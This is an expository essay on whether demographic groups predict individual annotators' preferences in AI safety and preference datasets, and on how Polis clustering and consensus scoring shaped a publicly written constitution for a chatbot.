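The developer first chooses the attributes and then decides how many people to recruit for each bucket. One option is to match the population's makeup. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) matched their samples for Britain and the United States to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Another is to recruit roughly equal numbers for every bucket, so that there is enough data to study small groups.

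Equal quotas distort the overall average, so the analyst corrects it with weights. If bucket g makes up a share w_g of the population, and a proportion p_g of its members prefer answer A, the estimate for the whole population is

p = Σ_g w_g p_g.

If a group is 5% of the population but 25% of the sample, each member gets a weight of 0.2. If the same group were 1% of the sample, each member would get a weight of 5. After weighting, the developer can average the judgments in each bucket, train a separate model for each bucket, or give one model each person's attributes as extra input.

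### Different averages, poor predictions

The claim that demographic buckets differ in their average preferences is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that knowing someone's bucket tells you what that person prefers.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. The history of racial violence in America is an obvious explanation for this large gap. But predicting each rater's answer from the majority view in their racial group would still be wrong for 16 of the 48 raters, or one in three, compared with 23 if the prediction were "unsafe" for everybody. Race accounts for about 11% of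 the variance in these answers. The figure is probably lower for most other conversations, because Homan and colleagues picked this one as an illustration.

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women prefer short answers to detailed ones. A developer who gave every man a model that writes short answers, and every woman one that writes detailed answers, would match the majority in each group but give 85 of the 200 people the wrong kind. If the developer pooled the two groups instead, everyone would get short answers, and 95 people would get the wrong kind. Switching from pooling to buckets helps 55 women and hurts the other 45.

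Group figures can even point the wrong way. Take two countries with 100 raters each:

| | Women who flag a message | Men who flag it | All raters who flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 54% |
| Country 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 36% |

In both countries, women are less likely than men to flag the message. But people in the country with more women flag it more often overall, so someone who saw only the country totals might conclude that women are more likely to flag it.

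Equal averages can also hide differences in how much the members of each group disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two of the women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. The two averages are identical, although the women disagreed far more. Eight people are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general, but the example shows that a developer who keeps only the averages loses information about disagreement within each group.

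### Differences that appear only at intersections

The best-known evidence for buckets comes from DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced it to study how safety judgments vary between populations. In the conversations, people tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged each conversation on 16 or more possible kinds of harm, and a rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they marked any of these as unsafe.

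Homan and colleagues analysed 1,340 conversations, with 60 to 104 raters for each and 252 raters in all, from the United States and India. They used multilevel models, which in simplified form are

rating = α + α_i + γ_j + β₁X₁ + … + β_kX_k + ε.

Here α_i is a baseline for rater i, γ_j is a baseline for conversation j, and the X terms record the rater's attributes. Each rater judged many conversations, so without the baselines, one unusually strict rater could look like a lot of evidence about that rater's group. In the intersectional version, the effect of race can depend on gender, age or education.

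Race and gender had a clear effect only in combination. The model estimated that East Asian women had 53.5% lower odds than White men of rating a conversation unsafe, and that South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either gender to rate one safe. The pool included 46 South Asian raters and 24 other Asian raters, men and women combined. Age also had a strong effect, but Homan and colleagues describe its direction inconsistently, linking greater age to fewer "safe" ratings in one passage and to fewer "unsafe" ratings in another.

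The interactions changed the interpretation more than the predictions. Demographic attributes and the phase of data collection together accounted for 28% of the variation in ratings without interactions and 30% with them. Ratings differed most between phases, partly because the last phase contained more unsafe conversations, so demographics alone probably account for a good deal less than these figures. Adding baselines for individual raters and conversations brought the total to 60%, with or without interactions.

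Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked a different question of the 350 conversations that the same 104 raters had all judged: do members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders? They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Their group association index is

agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else.

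An index of 1 means the grouping makes no difference. The researchers tested the results by repeatedly shuffling the raters' demographic profiles and counting how often a random group had an equally extreme score.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| All White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
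| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

No age group or gender had an index significantly different from what shuffling produced, and among the racial groups only Latine raters did (1.14). All five intersectional groups in the table were significant at the 5% level. Across the ten combinations of race and gender, chance alone would produce about 0.5 such results on average, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be luck. The individual results are much less reliable. Only the index for White men, a group of nine raters, remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

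The bucket of all White raters looks unremarkable because it averages two opposite patterns. White men agreed with one another, largely because they preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by nearly three to one, while White women agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Splitting the bucket by gender reveals this, but the smaller groups do not always share a view. Asian women agreed with one another about half as much as with everybody else. A model trained on their pooled ratings would represent people who had very little in common on this task, even if their average differed from other people's.

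### Do buckets predict their members?

If group membership were a good guide to individual preferences, giving a model each annotator's attributes would improve its predictions. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. The researchers started with a language model that had a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators between groups while keeping the group sizes the same.

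Models using the real demographic groups did not significantly outperform either the individual models or models using randomly shuffled groups. For women, the F1 score (out of 100, balancing missed labels against false ones) was 62.2 with the individual models, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups.

This is good evidence that attributes add little when a developer already has 20 or more labels from each person. It is weaker evidence about how much they help when the developer has no labels from a person. It also covers only one attribute at a time, in one American dataset with a broad definition of toxicity. Attributes may matter more when a message attacks the annotator's own group.

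The follow-up closed most of these gaps. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five datasets with a total of 2,614 annotators, who judged intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety (the last from DICES). The model received either the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an arbitrary number identifying the annotator.

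Demographic attributes improved the model's predictions on all five tasks for annotators whose other labels were in the training data. Each annotator's identifying number improved those predictions much more, and using both gave almost no further gain over the number alone. For annotators with no labels in the training data, the attributes were of negligible use.

If only one annotator in the data is a Black woman over 60 with a graduate degree, those four attributes identify her as well as an ID number would. Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had a common one. The model's predictions improved most for the unique annotators and showed no consistent improvement for the others. It had mostly learned to recognise individuals rather than to connect attributes with judgments. People with rare profiles might instead have had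 experiences that shape their judgments more strongly, but then some of the improvement should have carried over to new annotators.

Demographics look more useful in other studies. Orlikowski and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite: annotators' attributes improved predictions, while their ID numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), demographic details were the most useful kind of personal information for predicting Reddit users' moral verdicts, but five earlier comments by the same person on similar cases were more useful. That comparison matters most in practice, because a developer who can ask someone for four attributes can often ask for five judgments instead. In *Who and What?* (2026), about half of the effects of annotator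 characteristics appeared in both models compared, and much of the variation in labels apparently came from individual differences on particular items.

Occhipinti and colleagues used three of the same five datasets to test whether a language model can substitute for a group of annotators. They told 23 open models to judge texts as, for example, a Black annotator, and compared the distribution of answers with that of real annotators from the group, which is a fairer target for a bucket than individual labels. For models trained to follow instructions, naming the group often made the match worse. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. Instructing the models to answer as Black annotators raised their ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, but instructing the models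 to answer as women raised their ratings by 0.039. The match was worst for Black women. A developer who used such answers for a group with no annotators would record the model's stereotype of the group as the group's opinion.

### Variation within and between countries

Countries are the most common buckets in work on global preferences, and the evidence suggests that people within them disagree nearly as much as people in different ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in eight world regions. Agreement, again measured by alpha, ranged from 0.087 to 0.143 within regions and from 0.087 to 0.113 between a region and the rest of the world. Most regions showed a statistically significant association, but the differences are small, and even small differences are easy to detect with about 500 raters per region. Regional figures also hide differences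 by age. The "Sinosphere" region had an index of 1.00, the value expected if region made no difference, but the index was 2.23 for its raters over 50 and 0.41 for those aged 30 to 50.

PRISM reports similar results for chatbots. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The ranking of the models varied with where the raters lived. LLaMA 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. However, random samples of 100 participants also produced noisy rankings, so some of the regional movement may be chance. Within the American sample, even the most frequently chosen model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside others. Differences between people persisted when they asked almost the same question, so topic alone cannot explain them.

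PRISM participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about the same 60 prompts. For most prompts, the answers reflected opposite ends of one of two scales from cross-national research on values: traditional to secular, and survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. In every country, scores centred roughly on the balanced position, and a substantial share of people fell in each of the four quadrants formed by crossing the scales.

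Some of that spread must be noise. Each participant saw 20 prompts, and about seven of them would concern any one scale. With seven prompts, someone who picked at random among a traditional, a balanced and a secular answer would have a one-in-four chance of scoring below 0.3 or above 0.7 on that 0-to-1 scale. The survey therefore shows wide variation within countries, but that variation overstates the lasting differences between people.

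Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built next, makes it easier to separate the two. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, with a median of 67 per annotator, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore check whether a person's preferences persist across prompts and how much people from the same country disagree about the same prompt.

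The dataset also addresses a problem that no choice of buckets can fix. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a language model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. People who wanted such an answer couldn't choose it, so their country or age group would appear to share everyone else's preferences. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

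### Small cells, missing attributes and lone representatives

Some differences appear only when attributes are combined, but each added attribute leaves fewer people per cell. Four attributes with four levels each make 4⁴ = 256 cells. A pool the size of PRISM's, spread evenly, would put about six people in each, and a percentage based on six people has a margin of error of about 40 points either way. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 385 people per cell, or more than 98,000 in all.

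Real annotator pools are spread unevenly across demographic groups. Someone who belongs to a 10% minority on each of four unrelated attributes is one person in 10,000, so a sample of 1,500 will probably contain nobody like them. In the DICES safety data, the most common combination of age, gender, race and education covers six people, and many combinations cover only one. Some intersectional groups therefore go unexamined. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test some combinations of age and race because the groups were too small, and Occhipinti and colleagues examined at most two attributes at a time.

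A good statistical model can show how uncertain an estimate from a small group is, but it can't make up for having too few raters. Ten of Homan and colleagues' raters were Indigenous. The model estimated that those with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so the true effect could be anything from a slight reduction to a very large increase. The category also combined peoples as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, partly to protect the raters' privacy.

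When a demographic cell contains only one person, that person's habits are treated as the group's opinion, and a population weight can magnify them. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, for example, the accuracy of the first two annotators seemed to depend strongly on whether they were the same gender as the person they were judging (a correlation of 0.78 across 14 cases). The apparent effect collapsed when a third annotator joined, a man who judged mostly women and was about as accurate as the others.

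Missing attributes cause a different kind of loss. In Homan and colleagues' data, 44 of the 252 raters did not report their race. Another seven were grouped as "Other", made up of four people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, two who preferred not to say and one who had chosen "Other". This group was an estimated 2.6 times as likely as White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. That is one of the larger effects in the analysis, but the group is too mixed to tell whose view it represents. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language-processing research from 2018 to 2025, found that papers still substantially underreport annotators' demographics. Attributes that nobody asked about, such as moral values or past experience of abuse, cannot define a bucket either.

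### What buckets are still needed for

Defenders of demographic buckets can reply that buckets help find disparities between groups, even if they predict individuals poorly. Suppose a moderation system wrongly removes 10% of White users' posts and 20% of Black users' posts. Race is a poor predictor of whether the system will remove a given post, since 80% of Black users' posts stay up. The disparity is still unfair, and nobody can find it without recording race. Anti-discrimination laws commonly define their protections by attributes such as race, sex and age, so developers with duties under those laws need the same records.

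Demographic buckets are useful for audits because they can reveal large errors that an overall figure hides. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two percentages matches the overall figure of 50% but is off by 60 points for each group. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that demographic attributes are most defensible for defining and auditing a population, not for inferring that a group has one standard viewpoint.

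Demographic buckets are also useful for recruitment. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of 100 people choose a language model for everyone. When the sample was all White, the average rating across the whole population was slightly better than when it was representative, but non-White Americans tended to be worse off. A quota would have prevented that harm without requiring anyone to predict an individual's preferences from their race.

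None of this justifies training one model per bucket, or treating a bucket's average as what its members want. An audit by bucket can also miss people the system serves badly. In the earlier example, where men got short answers and women got detailed ones, 60% of men and 55% of women received the kind they preferred. An audit by gender would find a five-point gap and might reasonably pass the system. The 40 men and 45 women who got the wrong kind would not appear in it as a group, because what they have in common is disagreeing with their bucket's majority.

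## How does Polis form opinion groups, and what did they filter out of a public constitution for AI?

Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, groups participants by how they vote, while voting is still under way. People who disagree with the majority of their demographic group might therefore still be grouped with others who vote like them. Taiwan's vTaiwan project used Polis in a consultation on regulating Uber, and in 2023 the AI developer Anthropic used it to collect rules for a chatbot. A statement ranks highly only if every group tends to agree with it, so a minority's influence depends a great deal on whether the software puts it in a group of its own.

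### From votes to groups

The convener, who runs the consultation, opens it with some seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to one another, but they can submit short statements of their own for others to vote on.

Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) reconstructs the next steps partly from the software's source code. Polis keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and it sets the columns of rejected statements to zero. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions in which participants' votes differ most, which gives each participant a position on a two-dimensional map. Next, k-means divides the map into K groups. Like EM, it alternates between two steps, assigning each participant to the nearest of K centres and moving each centre to the average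 position of its participants. The software tries values of K from two up to at most five, and a smoothing rule keeps the chosen number from changing too readily.

Polis repeats these steps as votes come in, starting each update from the directions, centres and K of the previous one. Gelauff calls this a "warm path". The groups therefore depend on both the votes and the order in which they arrived.

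Large divisions affect a two-dimensional map more than small ones. Suppose 1,000 people have voted on every statement, with "agree" counted as 1 and "disagree" as −1. If a fraction f of them vote one way on a statement and everyone else votes the other way, the variance of the votes is 4f(1 − f). That is 0.91 for a split of 350 against 650, and 0.24 for 65 against 935. The 65 would have to differ from everyone else on nearly four times as many statements as the 350 to have the same effect on the map. Even then, k-means will put them in their own group only if that makes the groups tighter than dividing the other participants differently would.

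Most of the table is empty, which makes small groups even harder to see. Participants in Anthropic's consultation cast an average of 34 votes each on the 275 statements left after moderation, so in a group of 65 people, only about eight would have voted on a given statement.

### The consensus score

Polis scores each statement by its group-aware consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the platform's documentation, explains the calculation. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a randomly chosen member agrees with the statement, and then it multiplies the estimates together:

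score(s) = ∏_g (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2),

where N_g is the number of people in group g who voted on the statement and A_g is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they hardly matter once a group has cast many votes.

Take 1,000 participants in groups of 650 and 350, all of whom vote on a statement. Sixty-five people reject it, and everyone else agrees at a rate of 95%. If the 65 all belong to the larger group, that group's agreement is 585 × 0.95 / 650 = 0.855, and the score is 0.855 × 0.95 = 0.81. If the 65 form a third group, their own estimate is 1/67, or 0.015, and the score is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.015 = 0.013. The votes are the same in every row of this table:

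| Where the 65 are | Score |
|---|---|
| All in the group of 650 | 0.81 |
| Spread over both groups in proportion | 0.79 |
| All in the group of 350 | 0.73 |
| In a group of their own | 0.01 |

The cut-off in Anthropic's consultation was 0.723, so the statement would have passed in the first three cases and failed in the last. The 65 have the least effect when they are all in the larger group, which dilutes their votes the most. As a separate group, they could block the statement even if few of them voted on it. If only eight had seen it and all eight had rejected it, their estimate would be 1/10 and the score 0.09.

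The score also falls as groups are added, even if disagreement does not increase. A statement that 90% of every group accepts scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three, 0.66 with four and 0.59 with five. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter in a conversation with more groups. A convener who takes the top-ranked statements instead avoids most of this problem, because adding groups does not change the order of statements with even support across groups, but statements with uneven support can still change places. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups and recommends considering this when choosing a clustering algorithm.

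### How dependable are the groups?

Conveners, journalists and researchers often report the number of groups as a finding about the public. Gelauff's August 2026 study gives reason to be careful about this. He searched online for Polis conversations and analysed 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. The sample is large, with more than six million votes, but it isn't random, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the conversations.

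Gelauff compared the number of groups in the exported results with the number he got by clustering the final votes from scratch. He kept the same limits on the number of groups (K), so the only difference was that his clustering did not build on earlier clusterings.

| Groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
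| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The two group counts matched in 70 of the 112 conversations. The recomputation produced more groups in 33 and fewer in nine. Gelauff does not claim that the new counts are more accurate, and a higher count does not prove that Polis had missed a minority, because k-means, like EM, returns however many groups it is set to produce. But each extra group would have had the power to block statements. So in about three in ten conversations, some people may have lacked that power because of how the software arrived at its final grouping.

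Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups. The exported data include each participant's final group but not the intermediate states that led to it, so outsiders can't rerun the calculation to check the assignments. Six different random starting points gave identical groupings in 97.8% of cases, so the choice of starting point does not explain the failure. Gelauff recommends that conveners cluster the votes again once voting has closed, and decide for themselves what they want the groups to show.

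Except in very small conversations, Polis groups only people who have cast at least seven votes or have, at some point, voted on every statement available to them. Across 113,257 participants, almost a third of them from one very large German conversation, a quarter cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and fewer than one in ten are known to have returned for a second. Up to a quarter of participants may therefore have had no influence on the consensus score, which uses only the votes of people in groups. The real share could be lower, because some of them will have finished a short list of statements.

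### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented use of Polis by an AI developer. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, asked members of the American public to help write a constitution, which here means a list of principles for training a language model. A second model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers use those choices to train the first model much as they would use annotators' choices.

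The survey company PureSpectrum recruited a sample of 1,002 adults designed to match the United States population by age, gender, income and geography. The team relied on PureSpectrum's demographic tools, which did not let them include race as a criterion. A racial minority could therefore have been under-represented without anyone noticing.

The team also screened out people who knew little about AI. Participants had to have discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the previous month and read news about it in the previous four months. In trials without this filter, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is much easier than meeting both conditions. The filter would have excluded many people who don't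 follow technology news, though chatbots can affect them too, for example when an employer or a public office uses one.

The participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. This requirement reduced duplicates, and because of it Polis's seven-vote rule probably excluded few people.

Polis found two groups, shown in the published figure as 708 and 386 people. The total, 1,094, is 92 more than the number of recruits. According to a note in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post about the project, the figure shows the raw data before the team removed invalid participants, which probably explains the difference. The true sizes should be slightly smaller, probably still in a ratio close to 65 to 35.

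Getting from these votes to a constitution took three more steps:

| Stage | What was left | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | 1,002 screened participants |
| Moderation | 275 statements | The Collective Intelligence Project, using criteria set in advance |
| Consensus cut | Statements containing 95 distinct ideas | The two groups' votes, and the length of Anthropic's existing constitution |
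| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | The researchers |

The cut-off of 0.723 depended on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. The team wanted the public one to be about as long, so that the training method would still work and the two resulting models would be easy to compare. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, and the last one scored 0.723. With two groups, that score requires about 85% agreement in each, or 72% in one if the other is unanimous. The median score was 0.70, so the team left out more than half of the 275 statements. Some of those would have been included with the same votes if the existing constitution had been longer.

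### What was lost before anyone was grouped

Moderation removed far more statements than the consensus cut did. Moderators rejected 852 of the 1,127 statements (76%), whereas conveners in Gelauff's collection rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. Many of the 852 may have been duplicates or nonsense, and little was lost by removing those. The moderators also rewrote unclear statements where they could. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to a rule that the AI should never sexually harass users, which appears in the final text.

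Some of the rejected statements did express a view, however. The moderators removed one asking that the AI report illegal activity and another that would have kept people with a criminal record from using it. They had reasons for both, since a list of principles for choosing between answers cannot give a chatbot the ability to call the police or check who is using it. Anthropic says the criteria excluded statements that were technically infeasible or about product capabilities instead of values. Such a rule is neutral as written but could affect some people more than others. For example, if a blind participant had written that the chatbot should work with a screen reader, the moderators could have removed the statement because it described a product capability.

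Polis can also suppress a statement by rarely showing it. A formula sets how likely each statement is to be shown next, and it favours those that earlier voters agreed with. According to Gelauff, a statement with ten agreements has 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one with ten disagreements. Passes lower a statement's priority even more than disagreements do. Under the formula Gelauff gives, a statement that its first five voters all agree with gets almost 1,300 times the priority of one that its first five voters all pass on, if both divide the groups equally. People might well pass on a statement about a harm they have never encountered, so a report of a rare problem could get five passes and then rarely be shown again.

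Standard Polis used this formula from 2018 until March 2025, when a bug made the choice roughly uniform for over a year. Anthropic's consultation took place before then, but it ran on a modified version of the software. High agreement is also normal on Polis. In Gelauff's collection, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Much of the broad agreement in Huang and colleagues' data could come from the format, though it may also reflect common ground among the public on how AI should behave, as they interpret it.

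### What the two groups filtered out

To see what grouping itself removes, compare the consensus score with the pooled rate of agreement. Here are three invented statements, with 65% of participants in group A and 35% in group B:

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Pooled agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.665 |
| 70% | 95% | 79% | 0.665 |

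The first two statements are equally popular overall, but only the first meets the cutoff. The smaller group's doubts count as much as the larger group's would, although it has about half as many members. The statements that pooling would have kept but grouping removed were mostly ones that the larger group liked and the smaller one did not. Grouping therefore protects a minority of 35%, but not a minority of 6% that is spread across the two groups or sits inside one of them.

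Huang and colleagues give six examples of statements that were left out of the constitution. Four, including statements that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion and that it should be an ordained minister, were left out because few people in either group agreed with them. The other two were left out because the groups disagreed about them. One would have put the common good above individual rights and preferences, and the other would have put individual liberty above collective welfare.

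The seed statements show the pattern more clearly. The team had marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial. Nine of the other 13 appear almost word for word in the final constitution. None of the eight does, although one principle covers similar ground to the seed on conspiracy theories. The cut doesn't seem to have favoured one political side, since it removed both a seed that opposed censorship, even of offensive content, and one about correcting historical injustices.

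Two of the missing seeds, "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives", concern minorities directly. The absence of the second is especially noticeable because Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about not harming or offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, and the public one has none. Neither seed is among the six examples that Huang and colleagues explain, and each could be missing for at least two reasons. Most people in both groups may have disliked it, in which case pooling would have removed it too, or it may have done well in one group and badly in the other, in which case grouping could have caused its removal.

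The team released the voting data and code, so anyone can rank the 275 statements by pooled agreement, take the top ones until they contain 95 ideas, and compare them with the statements chosen for the constitution. Grouping removed any statement that appears only in the pooled list. The comparison would not show how people outside the United States felt about the seed statement on non-Western perspectives, because the project recruited only US residents.

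Some minority concerns survived the process. Several participants asked that the AI be accessible to people with disabilities, and the final text includes a principle about this, which Anthropic's own constitution lacked. Other principles call for acceptance of people of different races, religions and sexual orientations, and oppose racism and sexism. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public constitution was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories, with a relatively large improvement for disability. Rules about treating everyone well passed easily however participants were grouped, while the rules that failed would have put some people's needs first or taken a side in a known political dispute.

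The low level of conflict in the data also doesn't rule out a minority that disagreed consistently. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the difference between the shares of agree and disagree votes, so 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. The median statement scored 0.25, which corresponds to 87.5% agreeing and 12.5% disagreeing if nobody passed. The dissenters may have been a different eighth of the participants each time, as happens when people share most values but have a few odd opinions, or they may have been the same 125 people. The index would be the same in both cases because it is calculated one statement at a time.

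### The lowest agreement in any named group

Some projects decide in advance which groups matter instead of using Polis's clustering. They rank statements by max-min agreement, which is the rate of agreement in whichever group agrees least. In the example with groups of 650 and 350, this score would be 0.855. Unlike the consensus score, it doesn't fall when someone adds another group that agrees as much as the others.

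Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used this measure in an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI. They asked Americans how AI assistants should deal with medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts, using Remesh, a platform where participants answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. They selected the answers with the highest max-min agreement, had GPT-4 turn them into draft policies, and revised these with help from experts and more members of the public. About 1,000 people then voted on each final policy. Overall support was between 75% and 81%, and support was at least 70% in every segment by age, gender, religion, race, education or political party. Each policy took about two weeks and $10,000.

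This is better evidence of broad support than an overall percentage, and outsiders can easily check it because they can see how the segments were defined. But the lowest figure in each case was only five or six points below the overall one, and some of that gap may be chance. If 20 separate segments of 50 people all had a true support rate of 78%, the lowest observed figure would still average about 67%. Max-min agreement therefore tends to fall as segments become smaller and more numerous, even if opinion is the same in all of them.

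Like an audit by demographic group, the measure also misses people who share a view but are spread across segments. At 75% support, about 250 of 1,000 voters did not support the policy. If they were spread evenly across the segments, every segment would show 75% support.

Choosing groups by hand can still protect people whom an algorithm would probably merge with others. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 dialogue among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The organisers made Palestinian citizens of Israel a third group, with power equal to that of the Israeli and Palestinian groups, because they may not identify fully with either and a two-way division risked marginalising them. Every joint statement had at least 84% agreement in each of the three groups. The participants were all peacebuilders,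 so their agreement is weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general.

As the number of groups grows, max-min agreement is more likely to exclude a statement that bridges the main divide because one small subgroup shows low agreement. That low agreement might be a prediction error, since participants vote on only a sample of statements and software predicts the rest. Konya and colleagues therefore added statements chosen by a second method, which infers the main division from the votes and is adapted from the Community Notes feature on the platform X. For the dialogue's final vote, they used no predictions and had everyone vote on every statement. This removes one source of error for small groups and is feasible with about 120 people and a short list.

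### Blocking a rule and getting one adopted

Critics object that consensus methods hide variety, and the public constitution gives some support to this view. Its principles include choosing the answer that "has the most good qualities", is "most acceptable" or is "as smart as possible". Hardly anyone could disagree with these principles, and they give little guidance in hard cases. The constitution leaves out the disputed statements, which would have given more guidance.

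Defenders of group-aware consensus can reply that protecting minorities requires this. If every group has something close to a veto, only statements that no group strongly opposes will survive. Under pooling, a majority of 65% could fill the constitution with rules that the other 35% reject. This is a good answer for a group that Polis has detected. In the earlier example, 65 people with a group of their own could stop a statement that 89% of participants supported.

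But the power to block helps only people who want to keep a rule out. Suppose the same 65 people want a rule that would protect them, and all of them agree with it, as do 60% of everyone else. When they are part of the larger group, its agreement is (65 + 585 × 0.6) / 650 = 0.64, and the score is 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.38. When they have their own group, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 × 66/67 = 0.35. Separating them makes their rule slightly less likely to pass, because their unanimous support no longer raises the larger group's average. Any other group that dislikes the protection can also block it.

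A near-veto lets a minority block bad rules, which is most of what it needs if the chatbot would behave acceptably towards it without a rule. But if the chatbot's default behaviour harms the minority, it needs a new rule, and consensus scoring lets any other group block that rule. The seed statement about marginalised communities would have faced this obstacle even if every marginalised participant had supported it.

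Removing a disputed statement doesn't remove the need for a decision. A user will eventually ask a question on which individual liberty and collective welfare conflict, and the model will answer it somehow. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, which in practice means to its earlier training and the developers who chose it. Konya, Schirch and colleagues list the same limitation for their process, which can't handle an issue that needs a decision but has no consensus. They suggest replacing max-min agreement in such cases with another measure, such as a count of approvals, though that would restore the majority's advantage.

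Huang and colleagues also mention that they could have kept all the statements and used each one during training in proportion to its consensus score, though they did not try this. A disputed principle would then have had a little influence instead of none. A statement favoured by a minority would still have had less influence than under a method that selects statements in proportion to the number of people who support them. Participants may prefer such methods. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a social-choice algorithm's summary than by the one from Polis.

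Other public-input exercises have kept more of the disagreement by describing opinion instead of producing a single list of rules. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum about AI chatbots with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It gives opinions for each country before and after deliberation, so a view can appear in the results without support in all four countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, which presents public concerns about AI to OpenAI as a "committed audience", lists the least popular statements as well as the most popular. Publishing an unpopular statement gives its supporters no power over the model, but it leaves a record that others can follow up.

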